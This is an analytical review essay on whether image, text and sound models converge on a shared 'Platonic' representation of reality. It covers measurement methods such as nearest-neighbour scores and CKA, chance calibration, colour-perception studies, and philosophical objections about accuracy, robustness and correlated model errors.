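Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their argument holds strictly only if every recording preserves all the information about the events, and they ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse. They suggest that with recordings that lose some of this information, models will agree only up to a level set by the information the recordings share and by each model's capacity. In the example, if nothing happens the remaining 40 per cent of the time, it takes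 1.92 bits on average to specify an event. The microphone supplies 1.52 bits. The other 0.4 are missing because 40 per cent of the time the sound could equally be thunder or a lorry, and it would take one more bit to tell which.

This cap is a proposal that has not been proved. Huh and colleagues say it may not matter much in practice, since CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks even though it learns only what pictures and captions share. They also found that longer captions brought language models closer to image models, as the proposal predicts.

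Two recordings can lose the same information, though. Suppose someone indoors keeps the log by ear and writes "rumble" for both thunder and lorries. The log and the microphone then both give 0.41, and both models place lorries as close to lightning as they place thunder. Models can therefore reach the cap on agreement without being accurate.

### What the models would share

Even with perfect recordings, the shared representation would contain less than the phrase "model of reality" suggests. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is symmetric, so it would be the same if thunder came before lightning. It also covers only pairs, so it can miss the danger of a storm that combines wind, rain and a rising river if no pair of them reveals it.

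The choice of window also affects the PMI. With a window of five seconds, lightning and thunder count as a pair for the listener who hears the thunder after four seconds but not for the one who hears it after nine, so their recordings give different PMIs for the same storm. The idealised world avoids this problem because every recording registers an event at the moment it happens. The probabilities also describe the events that somebody recorded, so a collection with too many storms can have a different PMI from the world.

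Huh and colleagues allow an event to be either the state of the world at some moment or just an index that links observations, with no further physical meaning. In the second case, the Platonic reality is the pattern of co-occurrence itself. That makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but a model could then be right about reality without representing that lightning causes thunder.

They call PMI only one candidate for the endpoint. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note that researchers don't agree on what models converge to, and propose a different candidate: which objects have which attributes. In their account, an object's representation is roughly a sum of arrows, one for each of its few attributes, so two objects have similar representations if they share many attributes. Suppose a thunderstorm and a firework display have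 four attributes each and share three (bright, loud and outdoors). If all attributes have equal weight and there are no errors, their similarity is 3/4. A model's design and training add bias, and limited data adds noise.

The two candidates often give similar results, but they would differ for a storm and a firework display. Comparing attributes would put the two close together because they share many, but PMI would put them far apart because they seldom happen together, as organisers cancel displays in bad weather. Bangachev and colleagues support the attribute explanation by extracting attribute-like features from existing models. These features often agree better between image and text models than the original lists do. If this explanation is right, it matters which attributes the models represent, because an attribute such as "loud" depends on human ears in a way that co-occurrence need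 not.

### The colours of things

Huh and colleagues tested the derivation on colour, using CIELAB as their reference. CIELAB describes each colour by its lightness and its position between red and green and between blue and yellow. Its designers intended pairs of colours the same distance apart to look roughly equally different to people.

For images, they took 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs. They treated each colour as a separate symbol, so that the learner could not see which colours had similar values, and computed the PMI of every pair of colours. For text, they put 20 colour words into sentences such as "This color is red" and took the lists that two language models computed for them. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that the distances matched the PMI values, or the distances between the language models'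 lists, as closely as possible. After rotating each arrangement to fit CIELAB, they found that images and text had both produced roughly the same layout as human perception.

This result is striking because the language models learned from text alone. The study builds on *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which measured the match. The researchers took the 18 most common names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples, and compared the similarities between those colours in CIELAB with the similarities in three language models. The highest rank correlation between the two sets was 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Simple PMI counts from web text reached 0.17, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The match was far from close, but it was real, because it disappeared when the researchers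 shuffled the colours.

A later paper, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), compares how language models represent descriptions of the same colours in different languages. It concludes that the languages share a pattern in how people use colour words, which need not match how colours look. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the similarities between descriptions within one model agreed across languages at between 0.15 and 0.7, but agreed with perceived colour similarity, as measured by CIELAB, at only 0 to 0.2. Agreement with CIELAB was highest in the early layers and mostly disappeared by the last one. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched perception three to four times better than ones like "dull teal". The models still held some information about the colours themselves,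 since a simple classifier could use one model's sixth layer to tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy.

Image models do not all arrive at the human layout either. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven of them with a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, and the best models had learned without any text, by filling in missing parts of pictures. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) describes a comparison of 16 networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which only CLIP models, which learn from captions, matched the fine structure of human judgements. The two comparisons used different measures of human colour perception, and different models did best in each. Both make it doubtful that pictures alone determine the layout, whatever the training method.

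Even if the models' representations matched perfectly, it would still be unclear whether they represented the world itself or how people perceive it. Colour is the standard example of a quality that depends on the observer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997), Galileo, Newton and Maxwell all held that physical objects don't have the kind of colours people ordinarily see in them. Others reply that a ripe tomato plainly is red, or that its redness is a disposition to look red to people. Huh and colleagues recovered the similarities between colours, which are particularly hard to find in the objects. The philosopher Mark Johnston uses the term "Unity" for the way each shade has its own place in a network of similarities, so that canary yellow is less like any blue than the blues are like one another. The encyclopedia notes that theories which identify colours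 with physical properties have trouble explaining these similarities.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared the colour similarity judgements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with those of people with typical colour vision and people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-4 rated the similarity of 93 colours, given as the six-character codes used for computer screens, while both groups of people had rated the same colours by eye. The researchers then removed the labels and tried to match the colours using only the similarities. Between GPT-4 and people with typical vision, 91.4 per cent of the colours matched correctly. Between GPT-4 and the colour-blind group, the figure was 1.08 per cent, or one colour in 93, which is what guessing would give. GPT-4's ratings still had a correlation of 0.67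 with the colour-blind group's, so the coarse structure was similar, but the fine structure matched that of people with typical vision.

The photographs are no more neutral than the words, because engineers design colour cameras and screens around the three kinds of cone cell in most human eyes. Two lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same to people, and an ordinary camera will often record them as the same colour too. The pictures and words in the colour study had therefore both passed through something like a human eye. In the derivation's terms, they were lossy recordings missing much the same information.

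Huh and colleagues could reply that the world itself shaped human colour vision. *Effects of visual diet on colour discrimination and preference* describes evidence that the visual system matches statistical regularities in natural scenes, including their colours. *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks* recounts how Buchsbaum and Gottschalk derived the visual system's opponent channels, such as red against green, from the statistics of natural colours. If eyes, photographs and language all reflect those statistics, their agreement is more than a human habit. This reply has some force, but Buchsbaum and Gottschalk's calculation starts from the responses of human cones. The layout of colours may well reflect how natural surfaces look to an eye with three kinds of cone. A bird with four kinds would have different statistics to adapt to in the same field.

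## Do models of images, sound and text converge in practice?

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from the mutual nearest-neighbour score, and researchers disagree more about how to interpret the results than about the results themselves.

### Counting shared neighbours

Suppose a collection holds five photographs, A to E, each with a caption. An image model places B and C closest to photograph A. A language model, which reads only the captions, places C and D closest to caption A. The models share one of A's two nearest neighbours, so A scores 0.5.

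Half sounds like a lot, but guessing would do just as well here. If the language model picked two of the other four captions at random, each of the image model's two neighbours would have a two-in-four chance of being among them. For k neighbours and n items,

chance level = k / (n − 1)

Researchers usually take ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.5 would be about fifty times that, so a score is hard to interpret without the number of neighbours (k) and the number of items (n).

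The score also ignores the order of an item's nearest neighbours, their distances from the item, and how the model arranges everything outside the neighbourhood. Huh and colleagues chose it partly for this reason. They had first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of similarities, and found only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same modality. They argued that the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

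That is sensible if the question is whether two models recognise the same things as alike. But the derivation from pointwise mutual information predicts agreement on every pair, including the orange and Bill Gates. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe this mismatch by ranking kinds of agreement by strength, with agreement on all distances at the top and shared neighbours near the bottom. The hypothesis predicts the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it shows one of the weakest.

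### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model came within 80 per cent of the best result. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied. However, 60 of the 78 had one of two standard designs and had learned by contrastive training, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests. Some of those 60 had learned from artificial images, which may be why they were both weak and unusual.

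The comparison across modalities used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The score for each pair of models was the highest found between any layer of the vision model and any layer of the language model. Language models that predicted text better tended to be closer to the vision models, and better vision models tended to be closer to the language models. CLIP models, which had learned from captions, agreed more with the language models than the other vision models did, but lost some of this agreement after further training to classify images.

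The highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times chance but far below the perfect score of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a major difference between the models. They found a clear signal when they averaged the language model's lists over all the words of a caption, but not when they used only the list for the last token.

To test the effect of caption length, the researchers had a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of pictures to various lengths. The more detail a caption kept, the better the agreement.

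### How much agreement appears by chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers a model produces for each item. Even if two models output only random numbers, their CKA is above zero, and it rises as the lists get longer relative to the number of items. In the 2024 comparison, the ratio of list length to number of items ranged from 0.19 to 8.

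The other cause is depth, because picking the best-scoring pair of layers can inflate the result. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the typical one. Larger models usually have both longer lists and more layers, so CKA can rise with size even if nothing else changes. Width barely inflates the mutual nearest-neighbour score, because its chance level depends only on k and n, but picking the best pair of layers can still inflate it.

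Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many such shuffles show what scores arise when there is no real relationship. They take as a threshold the score that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time, and compute

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

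with anything below the threshold counting as zero. For example, an observed 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes about 0.07, while an observed 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes about 0.13. The pair that looked less alike turns out to have more agreement beyond chance.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia data. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, but that models do converge on which items are near each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations among things, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

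Shi and colleagues think the correction may itself have removed the trend. Calibrating the highest of many layer scores sets a threshold that rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so larger models need a higher score to pass it. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and the researchers could predict the drop from properties of each model alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. Gröger and colleagues seem to have removed a piece of evidence for global convergence without finding much evidence against it.

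### Neighbours without distances

A neighbourhood score is local and measures only which items are related, whereas CKA is global and also measures how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences by using a global measure that doesn't compare distances. The measure is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. The more links two models' trees share, the more the models agree.

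All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would produce, and larger models generally shared more. From this, You and colleagues concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these account for about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models share. The tree therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k set to 1. There are more of the other shared links than chance predicts, but it is not established whether their number grows with model size.

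The findings on distance are sturdier. You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its distance, after putting both models' distances on a common scale:

weight = e^( −|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances and τ sets how much disagreement the test tolerates. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these three settings the models kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of their original neighbour score. Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter test lowers every weight. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models faded too. Models that agree more and more about which pictures are close to the storm don't agree much more about how close they are.

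Bangachev and colleagues have an explanation for this, based on their view that representations are sums of attributes. Two models may represent the same attributes of a storm and a firework display but weight them differently, so the storm and the fireworks would be neighbours in both models but at different distances. The researchers prove that if bias and noise are small, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which items are near each other, while the global arrangement can still vary.

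They also found that agreement depends on the items in the test. Language models and text-embedding models agreed better on common English words than on rare ones, and the pattern suggested that the error shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error. A test of familiar things will therefore give a higher score than a test of obscure ones, even with the same two models.

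### From a thousand items to fifteen million

A collection of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia contains few cars. If the query is a picture of a car, an image model and a language model may both pick the same other vehicle as its neighbour because the collection has nothing closer. Among a million pictures, the image model can find a car in the same pose, and the language model can find a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both choices are sensible, but they no longer match. A small collection therefore tests coarse structure, which is whether the models agree on broad categories such as dog or car, while a large one tests fine structure, which is how they order items within a category.

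Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 original pictures as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections. They compared DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches that remained in the large collections were near-duplicates the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

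The agreement expected by chance also falls as a collection grows, and a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what random choice among 15 million items would give. Koepke and colleagues accept that the models share something, but they argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance but near 1 per cent shows partial agreement at best.

To check whether the test was too demanding for any two models to pass, the researchers also ran it on pairs from the same modality: two sizes of OpenLLaMA, two sizes of DINOv2, and DINOv2 with the image half of CLIP. Their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Several of these pairs are closely related, which raises their scores, but DINOv2 and CLIP learned by different methods and still scored far higher than any pair of image and language models. The scores of image and language pairs still fell when the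 researchers replaced DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA with larger or different models, and when they used new captions of around 500 words for a million of the pictures.

The score for broad agreement hardly changed when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always contained the nearest 1 per cent of items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 items. The original test used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, also about 1 per cent, so it too had measured coarse structure.

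Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a denser collection. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the models did not change between the tests and Koepke and colleagues also describe the larger collection as measuring at a finer scale. Two models trained on the same modality can agree at that scale, but image and language models mostly don't.

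Another fall in the score does come from the measure. A picture can have many captions, and a caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of generated pictures per caption to twelve, the score for ten neighbours dropped from 0.119 to 0.012. A picture's nearest neighbours in the image model were now other pictures of the same scene, but the language model had only one caption for that scene, so the caption's nearest neighbours came from different scenes. Measures that compare all the similarities barely changed, which suggests the models were about as alike as before.

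### Would longer captions close the gap?

Koepke and colleagues tested whether image and language models disagree only because captions leave things out. They had Google's Gemini write descriptions of various lengths for pictures in 1,000 categories, then compared the models using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA takes the distance between every pair of pictures in each model, ranks the distances, and correlates the two complete rankings.

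Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that length, image and language models agreed on the full ordering 51 to 58 per cent as much as two image models did. Measured by CKA, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent, because a few broad directions of variation account for most of a CKA score. When the researchers kept only the three main directions of both representations, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the others. The other directions were not just noise, since restoring them lowered the correlation between two models of the same modality by at most 0.02, so each modality orders the details consistently but differently from the other.

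The contrast between coarse and fine is not simple, because agreement on the ordering within single categories reached 77 to 85 per cent of the same-modality level, higher than for the full ordering. Image and language models agree fairly well on which dogs are most alike, at least when the captions are detailed. Much of the full ordering consists of comparisons between unrelated things, such as whether a teapot is further from a lorry than a spaniel is from a violin. Huh and colleagues would probably say that such comparisons matter little, as with the orange and Bill Gates. But image and language models also agreed only partly on the average positions of the categories, at 0.79 against at least 0.94 for image models.

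Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, because adding more information no longer reduces it. This is plausible but not conclusive, because even 500 words omit most of what is in a photograph, and Gemini selected the details to include. A description of the storm might cover the church and the clouds for pages without describing the texture of the wet road, which an image model may use to match similar images.

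### Do stronger language models still come closer?

The trend in the 2024 evidence was striking because it suggested that the gap would close as models improved. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 55 language models, including many newer ones. They fitted a line to the models from 2024 and checked whether it predicted how well later models agreed with DINOv2. On tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average, because agreement had levelled off. The trend partly continued on two older measures, which are closer to plain text prediction.

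The captions also affect the result. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a newer image model, DINOv3. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46. With careful descriptions written by people it was 0.66, and it fell only to 0.59 when a language model cut these descriptions to a tenth of their length. Noise in the captions therefore mattered more than their length. The correlation was 0.73 for a science test, but there was no significant relationship for mathematical problems. This makes sense if the models share knowledge of what things are like, which helps little with arithmetic.

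Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns coarse structure. Koepke and colleagues had also found that the trend holds among a million items if the number of neighbours grows in proportion, but disappears if it stays at ten. The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Stronger language models agree more with image models about coarse structure, provided the captions are informative, but nobody has yet found the same trend for fine structure across modalities.

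Herbst and colleagues also report comparison scores. On the better captions, separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match pictures with text. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. CLIP can score lower because its training rewards placing a picture close to its own caption, whereas the score measures whether pictures have the same neighbours among pictures as their captions have among captions.

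The agreement was also confined to part of each model, so much of what each model computes is not shared even where two models converge. The agreement was strongest in later layers, but never in the last one. About 100 dimensions captured most of it, although the language models' lists had between 1,536 and 5,120 entries.

### Sound and video

Researchers have measured convergence far less for sound than for pictures. Koepke and colleagues compared a sound model with a language model on up to 100,000 captioned recordings, and a video model with the same language model on as many captioned clips. In both comparisons, as with pictures, the score fell as the collection grew when it was based on a fixed number of neighbours, but was stable when it was based on the nearest 1 per cent.

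Stronger language models agreed slightly more with the video model, but no more with the sound model. The researchers suspect that the terse captions for sounds explain the lack of improvement. If a recording of a storm is captioned only "thunder and rain", even a very capable language model has almost nothing to distinguish it from other storms. Nobody has yet repeated the test with rich descriptions of sounds, so the trend reported for pictures has not been shown for sound.

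There is more evidence for video. Gröger et al. found that larger language models shared more neighbours with large video models, but the size of the language model made no difference with small video models. You et al. found significant agreement on neighbours in all 143 pairs of video and language models they tested, but again much less agreement on distances.

*Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) reports that models which do better at tasks such as detecting acoustic events and classifying music also match brain scans of the auditory cortex more closely. It treats this as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. But the brain and the models are both processing sound, so the finding is more like the high agreement between two image models than the disputed agreement between models of different modalities.

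### Which pictures produce agreement?

An average over 1,024 pictures hides large differences between them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of four image models to match one another as closely as possible, then measured how much the models still disagreed on each picture. On pictures where the image models agreed, their agreement with language models was up to twice as high as on pictures where they disagreed. The study qualifies the original hypothesis, which Brian Cheung also co-authored, by finding that convergence depends on which pictures the models are given.

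Two of the four image models were versions of CLIP, which learned from captions, so choosing pictures on which the models agree may favour pictures that are easy to describe. The effect was just as clear for DINOv2, which learned without text, but the CLIP models had still helped select the pictures. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what these pictures have in common. An obvious guess is that they are plain photographs of one familiar object.

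Photographs and captions are also static, but much of what might be called a model of reality concerns what happens next. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action, such as pushing a block. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models in five simulated environments. They used a different image model to process each world model's visual input, left the image models unchanged, and compared the layers that learned to predict.

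At first these layers were usually less alike than the image models that fed them. With training they often became more alike, but no more similar to their own image models, so the prediction task seems to have created new similarity. In several cases the researchers could connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small adapter, and the combination could still plan. The exception was a model that used ResNet, an older type of image network, which stayed different throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to its design, but it was also the worst at planning in most of the environments, which fits equally well with the older observation that weak models differ. All the predictors had the same architecture and were trained on the same simulations, which makes convergence much easier than it is between models trained on photographs and models trained on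 text.

### Overlapping Umwelten

Koepke and colleagues propose replacing the analogy of Plato's cave with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the "Umwelt", a German word he used for the perceptual world of a particular animal. A tick senses temperature differences and a bat senses echoes, so their perceptual worlds overlap only in part, even if they live in the same wood. On this view, image models and language models have Umwelten that overlap in coarse structure. A score comparing two models then measures how well one's representation translates into the other's, and a higher score need not mean that both are approaching the same representation.

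The comparison fits the measurements but goes slightly beyond them, because an animal's Umwelt includes what the animal can do and what matters to it, and a table of similarities between photographs contains neither. The cap on agreement that Huh and colleagues proposed also allows for representations that overlap but are far from identical, and the new results suggest that this cap matters a good deal in practice.

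The two sides could agree on every measurement and still differ over what counts as the same representation. Two libraries might hold the same books, with one shelving them by subject and the other by subject and then by date. The history books would be together in both, but the ten books nearest to any given one would often differ, even though neither library had a book missing or misplaced. Huh and colleagues define a representation by the similarities between the things it represents, so the two libraries would count as different by their standard, even though a short set of instructions could turn one arrangement into the other.

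## Does agreement between models show that they are right?

Even if the measurements had come out exactly as Huh and colleagues hoped, with image and language models agreeing about every pair of items, the models could all still be wrong. Two witnesses may give the same account of a road accident because both saw it, or because one told the other about it.

### Five claims in one hypothesis

Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five claims that Huh and colleagues defend together:

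- Shared structure: representations from different languages and modalities have a common structure.
- Convergence: the common structure is growing.
- Accuracy: the common structure represents the world accurately.
- Increasing accuracy: the common structure is becoming more accurate.
- Fundamentality: the common structure represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Everything else on the list depends on shared structure, since models must have a structure in common before it can grow or be accurate. Ramidi and Scharp also think that increasing accuracy and fundamentality depend on accuracy. One could dispute this for increasing accuracy, because a bad map can improve for years and still be inaccurate. Nothing else on the list depends on convergence. What models share could become more accurate without growing, and models could also agree more every year about something false.

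Neighbour scores are evidence about whether models share structure and are converging. Huh and colleagues link these scores to accuracy by pointing out that language models closer to an image model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This is some evidence that agreement goes with accuracy, but a model can do well on a common-sense test by reproducing the assumptions of the people who wrote the test.

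Ramidi and Scharp accept that the models share structure, reject the claim that this structure is fundamental, and take no position on whether it is accurate. A representation can be objective in the sense of the accuracy test without being fundamental, just as a street map can be right about every street without describing the atoms in the road.

### Dragons, warm hands and emeralds

Ramidi and Scharp aim their arguments at fundamentality, but some of them also raise problems for accuracy. In a model of English, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", and in a model of Portuguese, the word for dragon is close to "serpente" and "monstro". In an image model, pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Real dragons can't explain this agreement, because there aren't any. Ramidi and Scharp add that the idealised world of Huh and colleagues, in which every text or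 picture records an event, excludes such cases.

That last point is too strong, since Huh and colleagues allow an event to be just an index that links observations. Models that place dragons among serpents can be called right about what people write and draw, but not about animals. A neighbour score cannot distinguish these two kinds of accuracy, because dragons and crocodiles can have equally stable places in every model's space, although only crocodiles exist. A language model can also learn from its training text that dragons are mythical, but one cannot infer this from their place among serpents and monsters.

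Other shared concepts depend on the observer. Ramidi and Scharp recall an experiment suggested by the English philosopher John Locke, in which a person warms one hand in hot water and cools the other in cold water, then puts both into water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Models of many languages might place "hot" and "cold" in matching positions only because all the speakers feel temperature through their skin. A realist can reply that "hot" describes a real relation between the hand and the water. On that view "hot" can be accurate, but it is still not invariant, because the same water is hot relative to one hand and cold relative to the other.

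Their last example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". In Ramidi and Scharp's version, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, yet people expect an emerald dug up in 2060 to be green rather than grue. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition has two parts, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a two-part definition to explain "green". Ramidi and Scharp conclude that ordinary concepts may be just as contrived when defined in terms of whatever is fundamental.

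Every existing model has learned from recordings made before 2050. If they all treat emeralds alike, that fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so their agreement is no reason to prefer one over the other. The same is true of human scientists, so grue is a problem for anyone who learns from experience, not just AI models.

Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation of the shared structure, based partly on a remark by Søgaard, is that words people use together tend to refer to things people experience together. A description of a hiking trip will probably mention a mountain, a trail and camping, and photographs of the trip will probably show them too. On this explanation, the world causes the agreement through human experience, so the pictures and the words can both leave out what people regularly overlook and include what people regularly add.

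### A dog, or a horse in bad light

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the more basic difficulty that alignment scores do not establish what a model's states represent. They take the problem from Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind. Suppose that a certain state occurs in a person's brain whenever that person sees a dog. The dog causes the state, but so do the light reflected from the dog and the pattern on the retina, and in bad light a horse sometimes causes it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "a dog, or a horse in bad light". It would therefore be correct when the person sees the horse, and by the same reasoning no state could ever be mistaken. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or".

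Suppose two image models both respond to horses at dusk the same way they respond to dogs. One could describe both as representing dogs and making some mistakes, or as representing dogs-or-horses-at-dusk and making none. Their accuracy depends on which description is right, but their alignment score is the same either way.

One influential answer, from the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, is that what a state represents depends on its function. On this view, a state represents dogs if it evolved because responding to dogs helped the animal's ancestors, so the state is in error when a horse triggers it. Donald Davidson's story of the "Swampman" challenges such theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact copy of a human being. The copy behaves just like a person, but his states have no evolutionary history, so the theory implies that they represent nothing.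 Language models have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren therefore prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and design can also give states their functions. On that version, the Swampman's states would come to represent things as he learned from his successes and failures.

For AI, researchers would have to find the part of a model that carries some information, identify the later parts that use it, and show how that use makes the model succeed or fail at a task. For this, Landau and Keren recommend mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a captioning model that later layers use to choose the word "dog". Training rewarded that choice for pictures of dogs and penalised it for pictures of horses. The pattern's function is then to pick out dogs, so its response to the horse at dusk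 is a mistake.

This proposal is sensible but awkward for models that only predict text, because training rewards them for predicting what people write. If most writers repeat a false belief about lightning, a state that leads the model to repeat it performs its function. That function might be to represent what people say about the weather rather than the weather itself.

Landau and Keren also argue that the calibration study by Gröger and colleagues shows that Fodor's problem matters in practice. The connection seems loose, because Gröger and colleagues removed similarity that arises by chance, and the problem of the horse at dusk would remain even if none of the similarity between two models were due to chance.

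The accuracy test largely avoids the problem, because it just requires choosing a rule for reading the model's numbers and checking the results against the world. Alignment scores only compare models with each other, so they can't test accuracy.

### The case for trusting agreement

Realists can reply that something must still have caused the agreement, since image and language models with no shared training agree about broad categories far more than they would by chance. The obvious candidate is the world that the pictures and sentences record.

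Scientists often treat agreement between different methods as evidence that a result is right. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes how they use several methods to "triangulate" on a phenomenon, a practice he traces back to Aristotle. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, call a result robust if it stays the same under several derivations that are at least partly independent, including the use of different senses. They mention that reviewers often delay publication until a second method has given the same result.

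Wimsatt finds this idea implicit in the old distinction between primary qualities, such as shape, and secondary qualities, such as colour. People can check a table's shape by sight and by touch, but its colour only by sight. If models of images, text and sound all agreed about something, it would seem to be more like shape than colour.

How much the agreement is worth depends on how independent the models are. Suppose that three models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and that all three answer "yes". If their errors are independent, this happens with a probability of 0.8³, or 0.512, when "yes" is right and 0.2³, or 0.008, when it is wrong. The odds are 64 to 1 that they are right. If two of the models merely copy the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for one model. If they copy on half of the questions,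 and nobody knows which half, the odds are

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008) = 0.656 / 0.104 ≈ 6.3

to 1. In terms of probability, one model gives 80 per cent, three independent models give 98 per cent, and three models that copy half the time give 86 per cent. Most of the benefit of asking three models has gone.

Models can learn from very different material and still make the same errors. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon) distinguishes evidence that rests on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent. It argues that different materials and assumptions are not enough to justify an argument from robustness. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) notes that Bayesian accounts of such arguments typically appeal to probabilistic independence. Photographs and sentences are very different kinds of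 data, but if the same people produce both, both can reflect what those people happened to notice.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Huh and colleagues adapt the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* to say that strong models are all alike, while each weak model is weak in its own way. If errors also varied from model to model, two models that both got a question wrong would usually give different wrong answers.

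In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so for each pair the researchers kept only the questions that both had got wrong. On the Hugging Face questions, the pairs gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent.

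Unsurprisingly, models from the same company shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, and this is more troubling for the realist. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

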